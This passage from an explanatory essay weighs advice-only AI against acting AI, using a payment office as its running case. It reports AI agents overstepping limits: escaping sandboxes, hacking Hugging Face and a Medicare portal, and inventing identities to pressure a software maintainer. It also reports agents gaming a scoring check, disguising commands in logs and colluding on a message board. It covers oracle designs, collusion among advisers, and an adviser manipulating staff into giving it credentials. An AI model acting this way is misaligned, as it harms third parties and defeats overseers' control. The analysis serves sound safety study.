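A strategic adviser might also talk people out of a correct judgement. The best evidence on how well current models could do this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in June and reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a human or an AI. Conversations typically lasted about fourteen minutes.

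The human persuaders had every encouragement. Among them were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Compared with a neutral chat, the average shifts towards the proposal were:

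| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| AI | about 13 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Debaters before coaching | 8.3 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| People recruited online | 4.7 |

In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a fundraising firm and an AI each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21.

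The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per message and about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words per message and made it wait about 90 seconds before each reply, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

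An office can use this finding by limiting how much the adviser may write. Jones and colleagues' result supports this approach, since a single line changed far fewer minds than a conversation. But the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion. It is also unclear whether length or speed mattered more, because the researchers limited both together.

The researchers instructed the models to persuade, so these results are not evidence that the models had aims of their own. The experiments give only a rough measure of what a strategic adviser could do if one existed. They also give no deference rate, because the participants were online volunteers talking to strangers about policy, where there is often no right answer. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI could sway the people who audit it, but did not test this.

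The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people contacted again five to ten months later, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about political opinions but less so about a payment, because the adviser needs the clerk to stay persuaded only until the payment is made.

### Oracles that answer questions

Long before chatbots were common, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the risks of an Oracle AI, which only answers questions, in *Thinking inside the box*. They assumed that human intelligence is not an upper limit for machines, so an oracle could be far more intelligent than its users, and that its goals might be flawed. Confining it to answers removes its direct means of acting but leaves all the work to people. They judged it safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous, because it could use its answers to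 manipulate people into giving it more control.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs meant to remove either the oracle's reason to manipulate people or its means of doing so. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it values escape above everything else, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. They also assumed that it could escape only through its answers.

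Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. In the payment office, it might work like this:

1. The office asks for the probability that an account belongs to the real supplier.
2. The AI answers, and software then decides at random whether to hide the answer, say for one invoice in a hundred.
3. If the software hides the answer, the clerk never sees it. She phones the supplier, and the software scores the answer against what she learns.
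4. If the software doesn't hide it, the AI's part ends with no reward, and only then does the clerk read the answer.

An answer that fooled the clerk would gain the AI nothing, because the AI's reward is fixed at zero whenever she reads the answer. The AI still has a reason to answer accurately, because the answer might be one of the hidden ones. It must not be able to tell in advance which answers will be hidden, or it would have no reason to get the others right.

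The scoring rule has to reward honesty about uncertainty. A common rule sets the penalty to the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the account is genuine and 0 if it is false. If the AI estimates the chance at 90%, stating 90% gives an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Stating 100% would give 0.10 and stating 50% would give 0.25, so the honest answer has the lowest average penalty.

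With three hundred invoices a week, the clerk would phone about three suppliers, which is little extra work. The larger drawback is that the office can ask only questions whose outcomes software can score without anyone having read the answer. To ask whether a treatment will work, a hospital would have to test it whenever the answer is hidden.

The answers also predict what would happen if nobody read them, so they can be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's forecasts became accurate when they were hidden but not when they were published. An ordinary oracle, rewarded for forecasts that come true after people read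 them, would have forecast 10.5 for the same company. That forecast would have been correct, partly because publishing it raised the profit to 10.5 (70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5).

A useful warning predicts what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because somebody acted on them. It also describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the AI's own planning model, so the office would not have to hide any real answers.

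The second design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", may choose only from a list of answers that people have checked beforehand. In the extreme case it can answer only yes or no, which leaves no room for a persuasive argument. The user gets no explanations and no answers that aren't on the list. The oracle must also pursue only the reward for its next answer, or it could spread a harmful message over several harmless answers. Two oracles could do the same together. If each may choose among 32 safe answers, they can send 1,024 combinations, which nobody has checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke would let the second oracle answer only after somebody has verified and rewarded the first oracle's answer.

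"Safe" here means that an answer will not lead to the oracle's release, which is a narrower standard than the payment office needs. The office's list might contain only "pay" and "refuse", and a clerk who defers completely will send €48,000 to a fraudster if the answer is "pay". A short list of permitted answers guards against manipulation, but it does not prevent a harmful choice among them.

Both designs also depend on the AI pursuing the reward its designers set, because they work by controlling the reward for each answer. If training has left the AI with some other aim, giving it no reward for misleading the clerk will not stop it from doing so.

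### Collusion among advisers

A company could instead have several AIs check one another, even though any of them might be acting strategically. It couldn't rely on Li and Hai's correlations here, because colluding advisers could disagree freely on ordinary invoices and agree on the one that matters.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argues that designers can readily prevent AI systems from colluding. He assumes that designers can build systems that answer questions at a superhuman level and can control what information each one receives. He writes that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that make repeated decisions and can observe one another's actions, especially if it can succeed without every system's cooperation. It is hardest among many different systems that each make a single decision,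 know little about their wider situation and have opposed roles, such as proposing a plan and finding fault with it. In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he adds that designers should limit which systems can communicate.

If he is right, the gain is large, because a company could get trustworthy answers from advisers that it doesn't trust individually. Suppose a harmful plan works only if every critic stays silent, and each critic has a 20% chance of exposing it. If the critics choose independently, the plan goes unexposed 64% of the time with two critics and 11% of the time with ten. If they are all copies of one model and behave identically, it goes unexposed 80% of the time however many there are.

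The measures also make the adviser somewhat less useful. An adviser with no memory of earlier cases can't learn a supplier's habits, and one that sees only part of the file may make honest mistakes it would otherwise avoid. Drexler thinks designers would often choose such arrangements anyway, because competing proposals and critics improve the answers and fixed models give stable results.

The main objection is that if twenty highly intelligent systems would all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, they may find a way to cooperate that their designers did not foresee. They might not even need to communicate, if each can predict what the others will do. Drexler replies that systems clever enough to infer that others like themselves exist would also infer that different systems exist, including hostile judges, and would see that collusion was risky. He also complains that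 nobody has stated the assumptions behind the case for inevitable collusion. That complaint is fair, but he argues his own case from design principles and reports no experiment. His argument is more convincing for a large, carefully varied group than for a pair of advisers.

The payment office uses two commercial models to check hundreds of similar invoices, which is close to the arrangement he warns against. If the office holds every payment on which the models disagree, one honest model can still stop a false payment, provided it detects the fraud.

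### Plans that need many people

Limiting an AI to advice has one advantage that does not depend on how the AI is designed. An adviser needs people to carry out every step of a harmful plan, while an AI that can act may be able to do it alone within minutes. Each person involved might notice something odd and mention it to a colleague, and a slower plan leaves more time for a warning from outside.

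Even very deferential people could add up to a strong protection. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of noticing the harm and getting the plan stopped, independently of the others:

| People the plan needs | Chance that somebody stops it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

A strategic adviser would therefore prefer plans that need few people. This narrows what it can do, because many large harms need many people. Emptying a company's accounts through hundreds of small payments, for example, would involve suppliers, bank staff and auditors as well as the clerk.

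The protection fails if each person's part looks ordinary. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing something wrong, twenty people have only a 2% chance of stopping the plan. Such low odds are likely when the adviser divides the work so that nobody sees more than a fragment, or when a million users each follow one piece of advice and never meet. The protection also fails if everyone who has a doubt takes it to the same adviser, because their chances of stopping the plan are no longer independent and the adviser can settle every doubt with one persuasive explanation. And if the harm becomes visible only at the last step, involving more people in the earlier steps doesn't help.

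An adviser's plan can also be very short. *Tools versus agents* observes that one of the easiest ways to reach almost any goal is to use a powerful AI, so an adviser's best plan might be to get people to remove its restrictions. In the payment office, the model could recommend that the company give it the account credentials to save the clerk time. After 999 sound recommendations, a manager might well agree, and the model could then make the next payment without anyone's help.

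## Advice-only AI compared with an acting AI under the same checks

A company that gives its model the account credentials can still keep most of the other protections. It can delay each transfer, provide a way to undo it, log every step, have a second model check each payment and accept legal responsibility for the results. Advice-only deployment should therefore be compared with a matched acting system, meaning the same AI model doing the same task by acting, with these protections in place. Advice-only deployment still has two advantages over such a system, because the clerk may refuse bad advice and the model can't touch the money.

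### Protections that software can copy

Software can impose a delay without relying on a slow human. In 2016 a waiting period in software saved nearly a third of the money in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a public ledger where programs can move money without anyone approving each transfer. On 17 June a thief exploited a flaw in the fund's code and moved about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth roughly $50 million, into a new fund the thief controlled. But the code prevented the thief from taking the ether out of the new fund for at least 27 days, according to a 2017 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On 20 July, with the ether still there, most of the network switched to a version of the ledger that returned it to the investors.

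The waiting period made this rescue possible, but developers still had to write the new version and persuade most of the network to rewrite a ledger that users had expected to be permanent. Some participants refused on principle and kept the old version running under the name Ethereum Classic, where the thief kept the money.

A payment office can arrange a hold more easily, by asking its bank to delay every transfer to a new account by three days. This gives the same chance of a warning as the clerk's habit of waiting until Thursday. The bank can also cap the number of payments per hour to match the clerk's slow pace. The bank should control both settings so the model can't change them.

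Changes may be easier to undo when an AI makes them than when a person does. Software can save a copy of each file before changing it and reverse two thousand changes as quickly as it made them, while a clerk who made them by hand might not remember them all. But the software can restore only what it has copied, so it can't reverse a payment.

When an AI acts directly instead of advising a clerk, its logs are simpler because investigators don't need to find out what the clerk saw on her screen, but they also can't question her as a witness.

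A company can also be liable when no employee approved what its software did. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. British Columbia's small claims tribunal summarized the airline's argument as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

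The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot gave information rather than carrying out a transaction. Still, the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and that reasoning does not depend on a person having signed off. A company whose software paid a fraudster directly would also have no employee to blame for the payment.

Finally, software can send every proposed action to a second model before carrying it out, whereas a busy clerk may skip the second opinion. OpenAI's programming tool Codex has a mode that runs this check on actions needing special permission, according to OpenAI's (2026) technical report on an attack by its own agents. If the second model flags an action, Codex either blocks it or asks the user to confirm it.

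### A worked comparison

This example assumes for now that the protections work independently of one another. A clerk receives 1,000 wrong payment recommendations. With a deference rate of 100%, she accepts them all, but she also asks a second adviser about half of them. The second adviser disagrees with 40% of those, and she drops those 200 payments, leaving 800. Outside signals stop 10% of the rest, leaving 720. The company then undoes half of those, so 360 wrong payments remain. If she refused 200 of the recommendations at the outset, a deference rate of 80%, the same steps would leave 288.

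The matched acting system never refuses its own recommendations, but the second model checks every case. That leaves 600 wrong payments. Outside signals reduce the number to 540, and undoing half of those leaves 270.

| Wrong payments left after each step | Clerk, 100% deference | Clerk, 80% deference | Matched acting system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's own refusals | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Second adviser | 800 | 640 | 600 |
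| Outside signals | 720 | 576 | 540 |
| Undoing half | 360 | 288 | 270 |

The rates are invented, so the totals are less informative than the factors that determine them. The number of wrong payments the clerk leaves is 360 times her deference rate. The matched acting system leaves 270, so she is safer only if her rate is below 75%. Experiments have found rates both below and above 75%, such as 56% for the family doctors with hard cases and 80% for the people solving puzzles with a chatbot.

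The acting system has an advantage only because it asks the second model every time. If the clerk never asked the second model, she would have to defer less than 60% of the time to be safer than the acting system. If the office's software asked the second model about every invoice before she paid, 270 wrong payments would remain if she always deferred, 216 if she deferred 80% of the time, and 135 if she deferred half the time. An office can therefore benefit from automatic checking without giving the model its credentials.

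### When the protections fail together

The calculation so far has an odd clerk in it. She believes every recommendation from the first model, yet she drops a payment as soon as a second model or a supplier objects. A person who trusts the first model that much may well ignore the objection too. The next table shows how many wrong payments remain if she acts on only some of the dissents and warnings, while somebody else in the company still undoes half of the payments that go out:

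| Deference rate | She acts on all dissents and warnings | She acts on half | She acts on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 180 | 214 | 250 |
| 80% | 288 | 342 | 400 |
| 100% | 360 | 428 | 500 |
| Rate at which she equals the acting system | 75% | 63% | 54% |

Perhaps the most natural assumption is that the clerk ignores dissents and warnings as often as she accepts bad advice. If she did both 80% of the time, she would leave 376 wrong payments, about 100 more than the matched acting system. At 61%, the two would leave the same number. But a clerk who refuses half of the bad advice is safer than the acting system even if she ignores every other signal.

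Her refusals may also overlap with the second adviser's dissents, since both are more likely to catch a clumsy forgery than a good one. Suppose that all 200 of the wrong payments she refuses at 80% deference are among the 400 that the second adviser would have caught. It can then catch only 200 of the remaining 800. She asks it about only half of those, so it catches 100 and 700 remain. After the later steps 315 remain, compared with 288 if the refusals and dissents were independent. If they always overlapped like this, she would let through as many wrong payments at 60% deference as the acting system does.

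The protections in the matched acting system also depend on one another. When the second model objects, the payment stops and somebody has to decide whether to release it. If that person asks the first model and releases 80% of the wrong payments that the second model caught, 920 wrong payments go ahead instead of 600, and 414 remain at the end instead of 270. That is worse than the result for the fully deferential clerk in the first table. The figure of 270 assumes that a payment stays on hold until outside evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier, clears it.

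A technical fault could also disable the hold, the undo function and the second model together, especially if one program runs all three. If that happened a tenth of the time and nobody noticed, an average of 343 wrong payments would remain. Such a fault wouldn't stop the clerk from refusing payments, because the clerk's refusals don't depend on that program.

### Actions that nobody asked for

These figures count only wrong payments. An acting system can also do things outside its task, and in 2026 AI agents did so on real computer networks.

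The largest known case began as an OpenAI test using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. They could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, and from 8 July some of them exploited flaws in that service to get online. They also used it to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and copied private data.

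Nobody had instructed the agents to attack anyone. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many already had a flag that they had obtained by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they got it. They seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how that program worked.

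Unlike the agents in that case, whose task was to break into software, an OpenAI agent in Australia only had to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the events using documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It found a way to run its own instructions on the portal's server without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

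The Medicare case shows that an AI asked only for an answer, as an adviser would be, can still act. The agent was given a research question and used its lookup tools to enter a system it had no right to enter. An adviser with a web browser is therefore an acting system while it browses. To be sure of avoiding unrequested actions, the payment office would have to give its model the invoice and the supplier file as text and let it return only text.

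The third case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran seven models on simulated computer networks, 122 runs in total. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
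|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that several cases came close to causing it.

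The maintainer's refusal is some evidence that it helps to require a step only a person can take. The attack on Hugging Face succeeded without needing such approval, while the attempt on the software project failed because the maintainer refused. But the maintainer had no history with the agent. The clerk has spent years watching an AI's recommendations turn out right, so she might have approved the request.

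### Why these are not ordinary failure rates

The rate of about 8% (10 of 122 runs) is not a good estimate of how often an office's AI agents would attack strangers, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had also not told them to leave real people alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope, though some agents with correct instructions also went beyond it. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

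The runs were not independent either. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. With so few separate events, AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

OpenAI's test was just as unusual. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model was an internal research model, and the test left out the safeguards used in the company's public products. 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents could also use far more computing effort than any customer can buy, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the message board. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents, but the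 agents recruited one another, so this share isn't the chance that any one agent would have attacked alone.

The Medicare agent also lacked the usual safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the breach happened while the company was evaluating an unreleased model. The case doesn't give a useful breach rate, because OpenAI found the breach by searching billions of runs and the number of comparable breaches its search missed is unknown.

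So none of these agents was a matched acting system, and OpenAI has some evidence that the missing protections would have helped. When it repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, the tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than a hundredfold in some experiments. OpenAI also replayed some past runs using the second model that reviews actions in Codex, which would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The agents in those replays had no chance to react to the reviewer. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and they concern its own products.

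Other details of the same incident give less reason to trust automatic checks. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. A second model is a useful check only if the acting model can't choose its checker and the checker isn't working toward the same result.

Agents also tried to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its commands as others, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scoring programs and monitors receive. The two statements may refer to different records. In the payment office, the bank's statement is a better record than the model's own account because the model can't edit the bank's statement.

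People also ignored warnings, as they did at Knight Capital. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised them that they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The pause rule seems more important than the earlier alert, because when a system keeps running by default, a warning only helps if somebody believes it.

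Discovery can also take a long time. Logs of the Medicare breach existed throughout, but they gave no protection until someone searched them. OpenAI had identified the breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, and emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister said that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had failed to detect it.

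### How much unrequested harm cancels the advantage

In the worked comparison, when the clerk always follows the AI's advice, the matched acting system leaves 90 fewer wrong payments than the clerk does. The acting system is safer overall only if its unrequested actions do less harm than those 90 payments would.

At three hundred invoices a week, the office takes more than six years to process 100,000. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, it makes 1,000 wrong recommendations in that period. Suppose one serious unrequested action, such as an attack on the bank's network, does as much harm as 1,000 wrong payments. The acting system then loses its advantage if the chance of such an action over those six years is more than 9%, or about one in 1.1 million per invoice. To be 95% confident that the true chance is lower, the office would need to process about 3.3 million invoices without an incident,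 which would take more than 200 years.

The office could learn from other companies that use the same system, but only if their models have similar tools and permissions. A better approach is to limit the damage a serious unrequested action could do. If the bank lets the software pay only accounts on an approved list, up to a fixed daily amount, a model that behaves strangely can't empty the account. But the limits must hold against a model that looks for ways around them. The agents in OpenAI's test had access to Artifactory only to install software.

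The calculation also omits harm that the clerk causes on her own. The model is right on 99,000 of the 100,000 invoices. If she mistypes one account number in a thousand on those, she adds 99 wrong payments, and about 50 remain after the company undoes half. These would make the matched acting system safer than a fully deferential clerk whose software consults the second model every time, provided the acting system did nothing unrequested. Letting her copy the number instead of typing it would remove most of this difference.

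### When each arrangement is safer

Where software can run the second check on every case and a held payment stays held, the clerk makes no more wrong payments than the matched acting system at any deference rate, apart from her own slips. She also keeps the model from paying anyone by itself. The acting system does better on wrong payments mainly where people defer most of the time and nobody can make them use the other protections, as in a busy clinic where doctors consult a second adviser only when they remember to.

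Acting faster can make an AI safer or less safe than one that only advises, depending on the task. Some tasks, such as keeping a skidding car on the road, leave no time for a person to act on advice, so an acting system is safer even if it sometimes errs. But when there is always another case to handle, an acting system can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. For such work, its pace needs a limit until somebody has checked the first results, even though this loses some of the speed the company bought it for.

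If errors are easy to reverse, the choice between advising and acting matters little for the task itself. Suppose the company can undo 95% of the wrong payments instead of half. The fully deferential clerk then leaves 36 wrong payments in place, and the acting system leaves 27. But unrequested actions may be irreversible even when the requested ones are reversible. A model that sorts invoices into folders can do little lasting damage if it has access only to the folders. If the same computer also holds the company's passwords, the model could copy them, and an undo function for the folders wouldn't reverse that.

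So the choice between advice and action should usually depend on how much harm unrequested actions could do. A company can reasonably let software act where the task is reversible and somebody other than the model enforces narrow limits on its access. It should keep to advice where one action outside the task could do far more harm than many ordinary mistakes. The payment office can use both arrangements. Software could pay suppliers whose accounts are already on the bank's approved list, while the clerk pays new accounts after calling the number in the contract. Only a person should be able to add an account to that list.
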